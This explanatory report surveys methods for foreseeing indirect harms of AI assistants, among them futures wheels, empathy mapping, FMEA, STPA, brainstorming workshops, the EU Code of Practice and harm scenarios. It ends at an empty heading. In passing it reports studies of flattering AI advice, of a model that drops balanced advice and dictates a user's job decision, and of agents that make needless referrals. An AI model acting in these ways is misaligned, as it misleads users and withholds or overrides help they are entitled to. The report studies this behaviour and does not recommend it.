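# Methods for eliciting and anticipating indirect harms of AI assistants

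## What is an indirect harm of an AI assistant, and why is it hard to foresee?

An AI assistant is a system built on a language model that answers requests or carries out tasks for a user. Direct harm is in the output itself, such as an insult or a leaked password, and a person who reads the output can usually spot it. Indirect harm reaches someone through later actions or other people, after a delay, or by accumulating, and a careful reader of the output may find nothing wrong. Developers and researchers try to find indirect harms in advance by brainstorming, writing scenarios (short accounts of how a harm could come about), tracing what follows from a single answer, red-teaming (deliberately searching for harmful behaviour) and testing repeated use.

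### Harm, risk and stakeholders

Calling something a harm implies a comparison. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), a paper on chatbots that people treat as friends or partners, counts people as harmed if they are worse off overall than they would have been either without the chatbot or with a more responsibly designed one. By the second comparison, an assistant can harm someone even if they are no worse off than they would have been without it.

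European regulators use a similar test. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), on reporting serious incidents, treats a malfunction as a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it, and it counts secondary effects. In one of its examples, a system misreads a medical image, a physician relies on the reading, and the patient suffers. In another, a recruitment system discards qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer pursues only those who passed. The draft excludes incidents that stem from users' unexpected errors. That limit is sensible for a legal duty to report but poor for foreseeing harm, because a user's mistake may be the step that leads to the harm.

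Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* that predicting risk requires not only naming a possible harm but also knowing how severe it is, how likely it is, and which groups bear more of it.

A stakeholder is anyone the system's use may affect, including people who never use it themselves. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines a "non-user" as someone who does not operate the assistant but is affected because it holds information about them, senses them in a shared space, or exposes them to its outputs or actions. Its review of 58 studies found 118 distinct risks, and workplaces and other organisations were the most common setting, with 31. Only 8 of the 123 roles it identified for the people involved were people who appeared merely as information in someone else's request.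 These counts measure what researchers have studied, which may differ considerably from what happens.

### A manager, some notes and a promotion

For example, a manager with rough notes on each member of a team might ask an assistant to turn them into year-end performance reviews.

The request is ordinary. *Gen AI Could Fix Performance Reviews—or Make Them Even Worse* (Dellarocas, 2026) reports that many managers already use AI to polish their reviews. Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired* found that about 65% of the managers surveyed used AI at work. Of those who used it to manage people, 91% used it to assess performance and 77% to decide promotions. Axios' *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* (2025) notes that these figures don't show whether managers were organising their data or asking a chatbot whom to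 lay off.

A harm path is the chain of steps from an output to a harmed person or institution. For example, a manager uses an assistant to turn notes into performance reviews for two employees who have done comparable work. The notes on the first read "drove the migration, pushed back on the vendor"; the notes on the second read "helped everyone through the migration, kept the vendor happy". The assistant expands each into three fluent paragraphs and turns the difference in wording into a difference in role, describing the first employee as a leader and the second as a helpful colleague. The manager finds both reviews polite and true to the notes, and signs them. Some months later, a promotion panel that has met neither employee compares the two reviews and promotes the first employee.

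Nothing in either text is offensive. Some evidence supports the assistant's step in the path. *It's How You Ask* (2026), a study of workplace writing, found that gender-associated wording influences a model's output more strongly than explicit markers such as names. The panel's step is a plausible guess about people. *Generative AI on Wall Street* (2025) warns managers that a model can summarise only certain aspects of a person's performance. A panel in a hurry may treat the summary as complete.

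Whether the assistant harmed the second employee depends on the alternative we compare against. If the manager would have drawn the same contrast when writing alone, the employee is no worse off than without the assistant. But the employee is worse off than if the assistant had first asked what each person achieved.

### Four ways of being indirect

An assistant can cause harm indirectly when another person acts on what it writes. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its assistant Claude to behave, distinguishes direct harms from "facilitated" harms, which occur through the free actions of a third party, and generally treats the facilitated ones as less bad. It compares a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a class to a future burglar. This distinction concerns blame and is of little use in predicting how much damage follows.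 Anthropic therefore lists closeness to the harm as one of several factors, along with probability, severity, the number of people affected and whether the harm would have happened anyway.

An assistant can also cause indirect harm through a user who is not a criminal. Integrity Institute's *When Constitutional AI Outpaces the Technology* describes a 2026 experiment by Myra Cheng and other Stanford researchers on flattering AI advice about personal conflicts. Participants who received this advice became more convinced that they were right and said they were less likely to apologise. Any harm would have fallen on the other person in the conflict, but the experiment recorded intentions rather than behaviour, so it is unknown how many participants failed to apologise as a result.

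An indirect harm can fall on a third party who had no chance to speak. *TrustMI* (2026), a study of how far assistants trust their users, describes requests that affect a specific other person when the assistant has only the user's account. Its examples include a complaint about a neighbour, a note to a child's teacher, and preparation for a difficult conversation with someone who reports to the user. Such harm is harder to foresee because a tester who reads the transcript lacks the other person's side too.

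Some effects appear only after a delay. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, cite the hypothesis that social isolation from overuse of technology appears only after frequent exposure, and in the hours between sessions. A test that ends with the session cannot detect it. In the promotion case the delay is months, and by then nobody connects the panel's decision with a paragraph an assistant wrote.

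An effect can be too small to notice in any one use and still be large in total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI assistant's wording lowers some employees' chance of promotion from 10% to 9%. No manager could see this, but among 100,000 such employees, 1,000 fewer would be promoted. Researchers would need roughly 13,500 employees in each of two groups to detect the difference by experiment at the usual standards (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of catching a real effect). Anthropic similarly argues that Claude talks with so many people at once that small nudges to their opinions could affect society far more than one person's nudges would.

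The four ways overlap. The lost promotion happens through the actions of the manager and the panel, affects someone outside the conversation, and comes later. If many firms use the same assistant, such losses also add up.

### Three layers at which to look

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published one of the first broad surveys of the risks of language models, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021). They sorted 21 risks into six areas, from discrimination to environmental damage, and marked each as "observed" or "anticipated". They finished the work in the summer of 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, and expected to have missed risks that only time would reveal. They also set aside risks that depend on a specific application, such as the performance reviews.

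The 2023 successor added an account of where to look. Weidinger and colleagues borrowed from safety engineering the principle that checking every part of a complex system does not establish that the whole is safe, and they proposed three layers of evaluation:

- **Capability** concerns the model and its outputs. Does it produce false statements?
- **Human interaction** concerns the people who use it. Do they believe the false statements, given how the product presents them?
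- **Systemic impact** concerns the society, economy and natural environment around it. Does public trust in shared media decline?

Evaluators can work on the three layers in any order, or all at once. For the reviews, they would test capability by giving the assistant pairs of notes that differ only in wording and comparing the results. To test human interaction, they would observe what managers change before they sign. At the systemic layer, they would compare promotion rates across many firms before and after the firms adopted the tool.

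Most safety evaluations are at the first layer. Of those Google DeepMind (2023) collected, 85.6% were at that layer, 9.1% at the layer of human interaction, and 5.3% at the systemic layer. Rauh and colleagues found the same imbalance in more than 200 evaluations published up to December 2023, partly because AI practitioners are used to automated benchmarks and like them, they suggest. The tests within the first layer were also narrow. Of 95 evaluations of toxic or unfair portrayal, 23% measured bias through the association of two genders with occupations. A model could pass all of those and still write the two reviews above. Rauh and colleagues argue that evaluations without context can measure only what somebody has already anticipated.

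Those counts are three years old, and newer work reaches the second layer. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) includes a case in which a simulated user asked a model called Terra for help weighing a stable job against an offer in another city. Terra first gave a balanced framework for comparing them. When the user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer, Terra wrote, "Turn down this offer." Someone testing only the first reply would have recorded good advice. The case shows how a model can shift from supporting a decision to making it, but because the user was simulated, it doesn't show what a real person would have done next.

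### Cascades

An AI assistant often combines parts from several companies, and harm can arise from how those parts interact. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, call this a cascade, in which components pass inputs and outputs to one another and their effects build up.

Their example is a company's mental health support chatbot. An employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late-night work. An outside service analyses the remark alongside these messages and classifies it as a mental health crisis. That classification triggers a crisis plan, and a language model writes a therapeutic reply that fits it. The employee had mentioned a moment of stress and now has a high-priority case and a formal report on file.

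The faulty part is hard to identify. Retrieving context is useful, and a crisis detector ought to lean towards caution, so each component could pass its own tests. According to Neumann and Singh, tests of the finished application may show that something went wrong but not which combination of components caused it, and developers tend to run them only in the settings they had in mind. No one company can easily check the whole system, since the model's provider, the host and the application's developer each see mainly their own part. Assistants that choose their own tools while they work make the problem harder, because the chain of components may differ from one request to the next.

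Neumann and Singh's argument is conceptual. They don't estimate how often cascades do harm, and their chatbot example is constructed. But the example shows that some steps leading to harm can be hidden inside the system, before any person acts. The performance reviews can cause harm without such hidden steps, since one model, one manager and one panel are enough.

### Finding harms, and judging what one has found

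Anticipation means reasoning about which harms could occur, without running the system. Elicitation means drawing harms out, either by questioning people or by making a system show harmful behaviour in a test. The two overlap when an interviewer asks employees what could go wrong, because the interviewer elicits and the employees anticipate. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) uses elicitation by running the system, searching for ordinary, well-meant requests that lead agents operating a computer to take damaging actions. Such a test shows behaviour that actually occurred, but only within the test environment. Reasoning can extend beyond it to the promotion panel, but may be wrong about what happens there.

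Either way, the result is a list of harms, which can be judged on coverage, plausibility and calibration. Coverage is the share of the harms that could or do occur that the method found. Nobody knows the full set, so researchers have to substitute something countable, such as the cases in an incident database (a public collection of reported AI failures). A harm is plausible if it could come about by a believable path, however rarely. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about one in ten of the harms given a 10% chance should occur.

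Plausibility is easy to confuse with severity. The scoring guide in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* rightly bases plausibility on whether the causal chain from instruction to misreading to harm is logical. But its 0-to-100 scale runs from "no harm" to "severe harm". A perfectly believable nuisance scores 25, so the score mixes how credible a harm is with how bad it is.

Coverage and calibration can diverge widely, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a review-writing assistant does ten kinds of harm in its first year. One team had listed a hundred possible harms, including nine of the ten, and had given each a 50% chance. Its coverage is 90%, but its calibration is poor because nine of the listed harms occurred when its forecasts implied fifty, and much of the list may have been far-fetched. A second team had listed four harms, each with a believable path and a 50% chance, and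 two occurred. Its calibration is as good as four forecasts can show, but it missed eight of the ten harms. If the first team had given every harm a 9% chance, it would also have been well calibrated, but its forecasts still wouldn't have helped it choose which harms to work on.

A similar trade-off appears when models look for hidden harm. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) gave eight language models 2,400 workplace requests based on accident and emergency reports, and each model had to comply, refuse or refer the request upwards. The models decided either alone or with advice from three specialist agents, one looking for latent downstream harm and the others checking policy and the need for oversight. With the specialists, needless referrals rose from 3.79% to 28.27% on average, and overall accuracy fell from 59.13% to 55.48%, but all eight models' decisions to comply were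 more often correct. It is unclear how much the hidden-harm specialist alone contributed to these changes. The models tested, Gemini 2.5 and open models of up to 32 billion parameters, are also well behind the current best.

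## How do teams brainstorm harms in a structured way, and does it work?

The simplest way to list harms is to gather a few people and ask them what could go wrong, but groups that work this way lose ideas. Only one person can speak at a time, so someone who is waiting may forget an idea or decide that the discussion has moved on, a problem psychologists call production blocking. People also withhold ideas that colleagues might think foolish, which is called evaluation apprehension. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) cites a 1987 study by Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe for both problems.

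Early suggestions also steer later ones. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia point out in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (2026) that people who assess AI systems tend to anchor on familiar risks such as privacy and security. In the performance-review case, a group that opens with "the notes might leak" could spend the whole session on leaks and never discuss the promotion panel.

Structured methods replace a broad question about possible harms with a series of narrower ones. The futures wheel comes from foresight work and empathy mapping from design. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) come from safety engineering.

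### The futures wheel

A team writes a change in the middle of a canvas and asks, "If this occurs, what happens next?" The answers form the first ring of a wheel. The team asks the same question about each answer to form the second ring, then repeats the step to form the third. In the version that Govers and colleagues used, an entry goes on the wheel only if every member finds it plausible. The team marks entries as good, bad or neutral only after completing the wheel, and then proposes a mitigation for each bad one.

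Suppose the change in the middle is "Most managers write performance reviews with an AI assistant". Two branches of the wheel might look like this:

| Ring | Starting from the wording | Starting from the time saved |
|---|---|---|
| First | Small differences in a manager's notes become differences in the role that a review describes. | Managers finish in an hour what used to take a day. |
| Second | Panels promote the people whose reviews describe them as leaders. | Managers stop keeping careful notes, because thin notes still produce a full review. |
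| Third | Employees avoid supporting work, such as training newcomers, because it never reads as leadership. | Employees supply the notes themselves, and the best self-promoters gain most. |

By the third ring, the wheel includes people whom no review mentions. The newcomers who get no training are worse off, even though the assistant wrote nothing about them.

Each ring depends on the one before it, so the outer entries are less certain. If every step had a 60% chance of following from the last, a third-ring entry would have only about a 22% chance of coming true (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). When outside raters scored the risks that teams had listed for a companion chatbot in the workshops run by Govers and colleagues, average plausibility also fell, from 3.69 out of 5 in the first ring to 3.55 in the second and 3.32 in the third, while severity stayed almost level.

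The rule that everyone must agree keeps out far-fetched entries, but it also lets one sceptic block a harm that only one member knows about. For example, if only one member has sat on a promotion panel, the others may not believe how fast panels read.

### Empathy mapping

In empathy mapping, a team picks a stakeholder and writes down what that person sees, says, does, hears, thinks and feels in connection with the system, in that order. The team then turns the entries into benefits and risks. Govers and colleagues had each team map two people, one the members could easily relate to and one they could not.

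The employee who missed the promotion sees a polite review, says thank you, and does nothing about it because it contains no error to correct. When they later hear that the panel wanted someone with leadership experience, they think this is fair and feel they should have spoken up more.

The map shows that the harmed person is unlikely to complain, so a company that relies on complaints to find bad reviews will not find this one. The futures wheel above does not show this because it traces events rather than what people know about them.

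But the entries are guesses. If nobody on the team is like the stakeholder, the team may write down a stereotype. Nothing in the method would correct it, though talking to some employees would.

### Failure modes and effects analysis

FMEA goes back to a US military procedure of 1949, and Ford brought it into the car industry in the 1970s, according to *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022). *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) describes the steps. Analysts list the functions of a system's parts or the steps of a process, identify the ways each can go wrong (the failure modes), and then identify the impact and cause of each failure mode. The paper itself uses the reverse approach, starting from reported incidents and tracing them back to the failures behind them. Working backwards ensures that the failures are real, but analysts who have only public reports can't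 inspect the system's components.

Engineers commonly decide what to fix first by scoring each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplying the scores. In an invented example, "the review turns a difference in wording into a difference in role" might get 6 for severity, 5 for frequency and 9 for difficulty of detection, which makes 270. "The review reveals a colleague's salary" might get 8, 2 and 2, which makes 32. The detection score is useful for indirect harms because it gives higher priority to failures that a reader of the output would miss.

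Multiplying the scores can also produce a misleading ranking. A catastrophe scored 10, 2 and 2 gets 40 and a nuisance scored 2, 5 and 5 gets 50, so the nuisance ranks higher, though few people would fix it first.

The failures a team finds with FMEA depend heavily on how it describes each function. If the team describes the assistant's function as "turn notes into fluent prose", nothing has failed in the promotion case, because the prose is fluent and true to the notes. The failure appears only if the team describes the function as "give the panel a fair account of the employee's work". *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* makes the related criticism that FMEA works from the bottom up, relies on the experts' own knowledge, and cannot detect complex ethical failures of the whole system.

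### System-theoretic process analysis

STPA is meant for accidents in which every part works as designed. It treats a system as a set of controllers, human or mechanical, that give instructions and receive feedback. An analysis has four steps:

1. Name the **losses** that stakeholders would not accept, and the **hazards**, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses.
2. Draw the control structure: who or what directs whom, and what information comes back.
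3. Go through each instruction or decision and ask when it would be an **unsafe control action**.
4. Write **causal scenarios** that explain why a controller might act in that way.

The third step uses fixed phrases. In the promotion case, one control action is the manager's approval of a review. The team asks what happens if the approval never comes, if it comes when it should not, or if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. For an action that continues over time, such as checking a stack of drafts, the team also asks what happens if it stops too soon or goes on too long. Here is one row of the analysis, written downwards:

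| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Loss | A qualified employee misses a promotion. |
| Hazard | The panel compares reviews that describe equal work unequally. |
| Unsafe control action | The manager approves a review without comparing it with the reviews of people who did similar work. |
| Causal scenario | The assistant shows one draft at a time. Each draft reads well and matches its notes, so the manager gets no sign of a problem. |
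| Resulting constraint | The manager must see the drafts for comparable employees side by side, with their achievements, before approving any of them. |

The row shows where somebody could have prevented the harm and the missing feedback that explains why nobody did. The futures wheel included neither, going straight from unequal reviews to unequal promotions. But nothing in the row leads to the untrained newcomers, because STPA works back from a list of losses, and a team is unlikely to have listed "newcomers go untrained" as a loss for a writing tool. It therefore makes sense to run a futures wheel first, take the losses from its outer rings, and then use STPA to find out how the system could produce them.

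STPA takes a lot of work, and two groups of experts may get different results. According to *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), the method becomes very complex for systems that mix hardware, software, people and AI models, and the analysts' subjective opinions can make the results inconsistent or biased.

### Safety engineering applied to language models

Researchers have for some years proposed using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for the social and ethical risks of machine learning. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) describes the two methods as complementary and cites work on using FMEA for internal audits, fairness failures and "social failure modes". It found no study of what practitioners thought about using FMEA for such risks, and little such research on system-theoretic methods.

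Some later studies used language models to help the analyst. *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023) had a model propose unsafe control actions and causal scenarios for a simple water heater, and two people experienced in STPA judged the answers. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* is also a case study of STPA done with ChatGPT. We can learn from such studies how much effort STPA takes, but not what it would find in an AI assistant.

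*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) comes closer by applying STPA to a safety-analysis tool built on a language model. The controllers are the model, an output validation layer, a voting mechanism, an export gate, and the on-call engineer. Going through the four types of unsafe control action revealed a model call that nobody logs, two documents attributed to different model versions without any notice, a report emailed while validation errors remain, and a manipulated system description that steers the analysis. Each hazard then became a safety constraint.

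These are good finds, and someone who read only the tool's finished reports would miss most of them. But they concern the tool's own records, inputs and outputs. To identify indirect harms, analysts would also have to include in the control structure the engineers who rely on the report and the people who use what those engineers build. STPA allows this, since a controller can be a manager or a promotion panel as well as software, but the analysts have to choose to do it.

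### Ten workshops, with and without AI help

Govers and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on teams that brainstorm AI harms together. They screened 30 foresight methods, kept the futures wheel and empathy mapping, and used free brainstorming on a blank canvas as the baseline.

They began with five design workshops for 28 people. In the first two, 12 people used the structured methods without AI and described the help they would have liked. They asked for an extra member to contribute ideas, an expert to refine them, and somebody to sort the notes. The researchers then built a prototype on GPT-4.1 that posted its own idea every five to seven minutes. The 16 people who tried it in the other three workshops found it intrusive, and one called it patronising. The final version therefore responded only when the team asked. It gave short hints, expanded on existing notes, grouped similar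 ones and looked up related cases in the AI Incident Database.

The main study consisted of ten workshops with 54 new participants in the summer of 2025. Six teams considered a companion chatbot for emotional support, and four considered a system that monitors kidney patients and allocates transplants. Half the teams had the AI tool. Five raters then scored every benefit, risk and mitigation.

| | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidney system, with AI | Kidney system, without AI |
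|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| People | 15 | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| Benefits listed | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks listed | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Mitigations listed | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| Total | 242 | 163 | 138 | 98 |
| Average plausibility of risks (out of 5) | 3.86 | 3.56 | 3.70 | 3.65 |

For the chatbot, the teams with AI listed 48% more entries, the study's headline figure, but almost half of the extra entries were benefits. The relevant increase for finding harms is in the number of risks, which rose 20%, from 80 to 96. Raters also found the AI-assisted teams' risks more plausible, more severe (3.56 against 3.30 out of 5) and more probable, but no more novel or specific to the chatbot.

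For the kidney system, the plausibility of the risks did not differ significantly between teams with and without AI. The paper's text gives a 22% increase in entries with AI, but its counts imply 41%. Either way, most of the extra entries were mitigations. The teams with AI also had three more people, and they listed 3.3 risks per person, compared with 3.8 in the teams without AI.

Govers and colleagues conclude that AI helps with a familiar product but much less with one that demands expertise. This is believable, because a team has to know a subject to judge a hint or build on a half-useful one, and it may know companion chatbots well but little about kidney allocation. The comparison is partly out of date because it used GPT-4.1, which is far behind the models of late 2026 and has much less medical knowledge.

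The design is too weak to support the conclusion firmly. Only one team worked on each combination of system, method and AI help. For the futures wheel on the chatbot, for example, the study compared one group of four people with one group of five. An unusually talkative or well-read member could account for the difference.

The statistical analysis obscures this problem. Five raters scored hundreds of entries, and the model that Govers and colleagues describe predicts each rating from the brainstorming method and the presence of AI, with no term for the team. Entries from one team come out of the same conversation, so they are not independent, and treating them as independent makes the differences look more certain than they are. If AI help made no difference and chance decided which team in each pair did better, the AI-assisted teams would still do better in all three chatbot pairs one time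 in eight.

The quality scores are also opinions. The researchers recruited the raters online from people who work in law or AI engineering and use AI at least three times a week. The raters agreed substantially (0.71 overall on a scale where 1 is perfect), so they evidently shared a sense of what makes a risk sound plausible, but nobody checked whether such risks come about. Wording may also have contributed to the difference in scores. The tool's instructions required GPT-4.1 to be specific and include concrete details, and a concretely phrased risk is easier to believe. Fewer than a quarter of the entries came directly from the tool, so this can explain only some of the difference.

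Govers and colleagues also observed that the risks people wrote were more systemic and longer-term than those from the AI, which mostly concerned what the model could or could not do. This would be the paper's most important result for indirect harms, but it is an impression from reading the entries, not a count. If it is right, the tool's instructions may partly explain it. Each risk had to be written in under ten words, as a verb and an object, under one of six categories from DeepMind's risk taxonomy, which leaves little room to describe an indirect harm.

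After the chatbot sessions, people who had used the AI tool were also less anxious about the product (1.77 against 2.47 out of 5), more confident about assessing its risks (3.80 against 3.03) and more comfortable with using or recommending it (2.74 against 1.97). Govers and colleagues count these changes as improvements, but they could equally be a warning, because an exercise meant to find harms left people more at ease with a product that had not changed. One participant said that under time pressure the team became less critical of the tool's suggestions.

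### Does the structure itself help?

Govers and colleagues report that structured methods worked clearly better than free brainstorming, so they dropped free brainstorming when they moved on to the kidney system. The ratings support this for empathy mapping, whose chatbot risks scored 4.03 for plausibility, against 3.72 for free brainstorming, and also scored higher for severity and novelty.

The ratings for the futures wheel are less impressive. Its risks scored slightly lower than those from free brainstorming for plausibility, even in the first ring, slightly higher for severity in every ring, and about the same for novelty. The wheel is useful because it makes a team write down second- and third-order consequences that free brainstorming may never reach, though raters find those consequences a little less believable.

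Neither method fully tested the remedy for lost ideas, because each team had a coordinator who typed the notes and everyone else still had to wait their turn. A team could avoid much of this waiting by having each member write down entries alone before anyone speaks.

The starting material may matter as much as the method. Zhou and colleagues, from the same laboratory, had 40 young chatbot users, most from non-Western backgrounds, read a list of risks before building a futures wheel about a companion chatbot. Five teams read risks that AI practitioners had brainstormed, and six read the same number of risks from a network of language-model agents, each playing a different stakeholder, such as a parent or a clinical pharmacist.

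Teams that started from the simulated stakeholders' risks listed 21.1 risks on average, against 15.6 for teams that started from the practitioners' list. Both groups averaged 5.2 risks in the first ring, but the first group listed more in the second ring (8.7 against 5.2) and the third (7.2 against 5.2). The second group averaged the same number in every ring, as if they had added one consequence to each risk and then stopped. They listed slightly more privacy and security risks than the first group (1.5 against 1.0 per team) and far fewer social, economic and environmental ones (2.4 against 5.6).

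This is better evidence than a comparison of single teams because it comes from eleven teams, and it concerns the outer rings, where indirect harms are. But Zhou and colleagues counted and categorised these risks without having anyone rate them, so the extra ones may be less plausible. No team started from a blank canvas, so the experiment can't show whether the simulated stakeholders helped people or the practitioners' list hindered them.

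### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

Structured searches for harms are now part of how companies that build the most advanced models show that they comply with European law. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool for meeting the obligations of the EU's AI Act. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk", and its lead drafters assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such companies. xAI has signed only that chapter.

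The English text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, commits signatories to a structured process with these steps:

1. They compile a list of risks that could stem from the model and be systemic. The list covers public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must take account of serious incidents and near misses, of what is known about similar models, and of information from the EU's AI Office.
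2. They analyse the nature of each risk, including whether it can set off chain reactions or is hard to reverse, and its sources, such as the model's capabilities, its tendencies and the number of its users.
3. They decide on this basis which of the risks are systemic.
4. Whatever they decide, they add four risks that the Code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
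5. For every risk identified, they develop scenarios in which it might come about, in an "appropriate" number and level of detail.

Signatories must also gather information that is not tied to one model. The Code suggests literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts, expert panels, and interviews or consultations with lay people. The list is joined by "and/or", so a company could comply without speaking to anyone its model affects. The Code does not prescribe a futures wheel, FMEA or STPA, although a wheel would suit the first step, and STPA would suit a later commitment to model the pathways by which each risk might materialise. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

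The Code's definition of a systemic risk excludes many indirect harms. A systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, be able to spread at scale, and be specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. Unfair performance reviews could meet the first two conditions if enough firms used the same assistant, and discrimination is among the Code's examples of risks to consider for the list. But a fairly modest model can write a performance review, so the harm may not meet the last condition. A provider could therefore list it in the first step and properly remove it in the third.

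## How are scenarios of harm written by people, crowds and language models?

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to develop scenarios for each risk they identify, but lets them decide who writes the scenarios. A scenario needs more detail than an entry on a futures wheel. The entry can simply read "unfair promotions", whereas a story about an unfair promotion needs a particular employee, a manager with a reason to hurry, and a panel that sees only certain documents. To fill in these details, the writer has to work out the whole harm path.

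### Stories by news readers, content creators and developers

In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) collected stories about generative AI and the news from people in the European Union. They recruited 156 writers online, with 52 each of news consumers, content creators (such as journalists and copywriters) and technology developers.

Each writer had to write a fictional story of about 300 words, set five years in the future in their own society, in which generative AI creates risks or negative impacts for the news. The story needed a setting, characters with motives, and a plot that leads to some impact. Writers had to draw on their own experience and choose a main character from their own group, because people in a trial run had struggled to imagine characters unlike themselves. Each writer earned £11, plus another £2 if their story was among the best tenth.

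The researchers removed 20 stories that were off topic and 17 that looked rushed or machine-written, which left 119. They found 50 kinds of impact in the remaining stories. By their coding, only nine kinds appeared in all three groups' stories, among them job losses, inaccurate news, misinformation and polarisation. Twenty appeared in only one group's stories, 11 of them from news consumers, although consumers were the smallest group after the removals. Consumers wrote most about well-being and trust, and only they raised mental harm or fatigue with the news. Content creators wrote more about the quality of journalism, and only developers mentioned hacking or losing control of the AI. Only consumers brought up copyright, although content creators have more to lose from it.

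Some of these differences are probably due to chance. An impact that only one writer thought of can only belong to one group, and an impact that two writers thought of would fall within a single group by chance about a third of the time. The instructions also gave each group a different main character, so consumers may have written about readers' mental health because they had to write about a reader. Why the groups differed hardly matters to a team that only wants a longer list of harms, and assigning writers different main characters is an easy way to get one.

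The stories are most useful for showing how causes and harms are connected. In many of them, competition pushes journalists to publish AI text without checking it, which lowers the quality of the news. Social division usually comes late in the story, as a result of political and economic changes. Some of the characters who cause the damage are malicious, some are careless, and some knowingly take the risk because they fear for their jobs.

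Many writers also solved the problem in their stories, often through a brave investigative journalist, though the task had not asked for a solution. Happy endings make scenarios less useful for finding harm because the stories stop before later consequences occur.

### Stories about personal chatbots

Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024), in *My Future with My Chatbot*, used the same method for AI assistants. They analysed stories by 106 people in the United States, who could describe good or bad effects and then had to explain why those effects mattered to them. The session took 45 minutes on average and paid $9.75. A story could count in more than one cell of this table:

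| Effects on | Desirable | Undesirable |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 47 stories (44%) | 40 stories (38%) |
| Society | 5 stories (5%) | 26 stories (25%) |

The writers evidently expected chatbots to benefit individual users but harm society as a whole. Few of the harms required the chatbot to malfunction. Characters lost their creativity, critical thinking or habit of talking to other people, and some relied on a chatbot at work and were fired for the poor results. These harms are indirect, and several build up slowly.

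Some ideas each came from only one writer. One foresaw a falling birth rate as chatbot users became isolated, and another thought that people would abandon religion. A researcher who reported only the frequent themes would leave these ideas out. Their rarity doesn't show whether they are insights or mistakes. The frequent themes aren't necessarily sounder, since Kieslich and colleagues suspect that some writers were drawing on public debate about unemployment.

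Among White writers, 59% described something undesirable in their stories, compared with 44% of other writers, and the gap was statistically significant after controlling for income, education and other factors. The researchers found this surprising, given how often AI discriminates against people of colour, and they treat it as exploratory because the sample was small.

Because the writers were free to be positive, only 54 of the 106 stories contained anything undesirable. A team looking for harms would do better to ask writers for them, as in the news study.

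### How rigorous is research with scenarios?

In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten years of studies from the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery. They screened 555 records and kept 59 papers. Only 10 of these aimed mainly to anticipate threats. The most common main aim, in 22 papers, was to learn what stakeholders need and value.

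The field is fragmented, with six names for much the same method. People outside the research team often participate little. In 21 of the papers, they could only rank, choose or comment, and in 19 of those, experts alone had written the scenarios. In another three papers, the research team both wrote and evaluated the scenarios. Only two papers used scenarios written by a language model.

The larger gap is that none of the five aims by which Barnett and colleagues sort the papers involves going back to old scenarios to see which came true. The studies can show that people find scenarios vivid, or that the exercise changed how they think about a technology, but a company that uses the method to assess risk also needs to know how accurate the scenarios are. Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2026) have nevertheless turned the method into a guidebook for policymakers and others who assess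 AI risks, *Scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning (SSE)*. They argue that assessments should go beyond checklists and known impacts.

### Stories by a language model

*Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024) generated scenarios from the 50 kinds of impact in the news study. Its prompt gives GPT-4 one kind of impact and instructs it to write a story of about 300 words, set in the United States in 2029, without solutions, closing analysis, or characters who reflect on the implications of what has happened. Presumably the model tends to add all of these unless told not to, much as the human writers added their journalist heroes.

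In this method, GPT-4 invents characters and a plot for kinds of harm that people have already identified. It can write any number of stories about readers' mental health, but its prompt doesn't include an instruction to look for impacts beyond the fifty kinds people supplied. The method therefore makes known harms more concrete but does little to uncover new kinds.

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) adds a second step. After OpenAI's o3-mini writes a story, it is prompted to rewrite it as if a law had passed, such as one requiring publishers to provide tools for identifying AI-generated articles. Comparing the two versions suggests at which step a rule might prevent the harm. In the performance review example, a team could request a new version in which the promotion panel must see the manager's notes. If the second employee still loses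 out, the rule may address the wrong step, though the rewritten story is only the model's guess about what the rule would do.

### AHA! and its grid of stakeholders and failures

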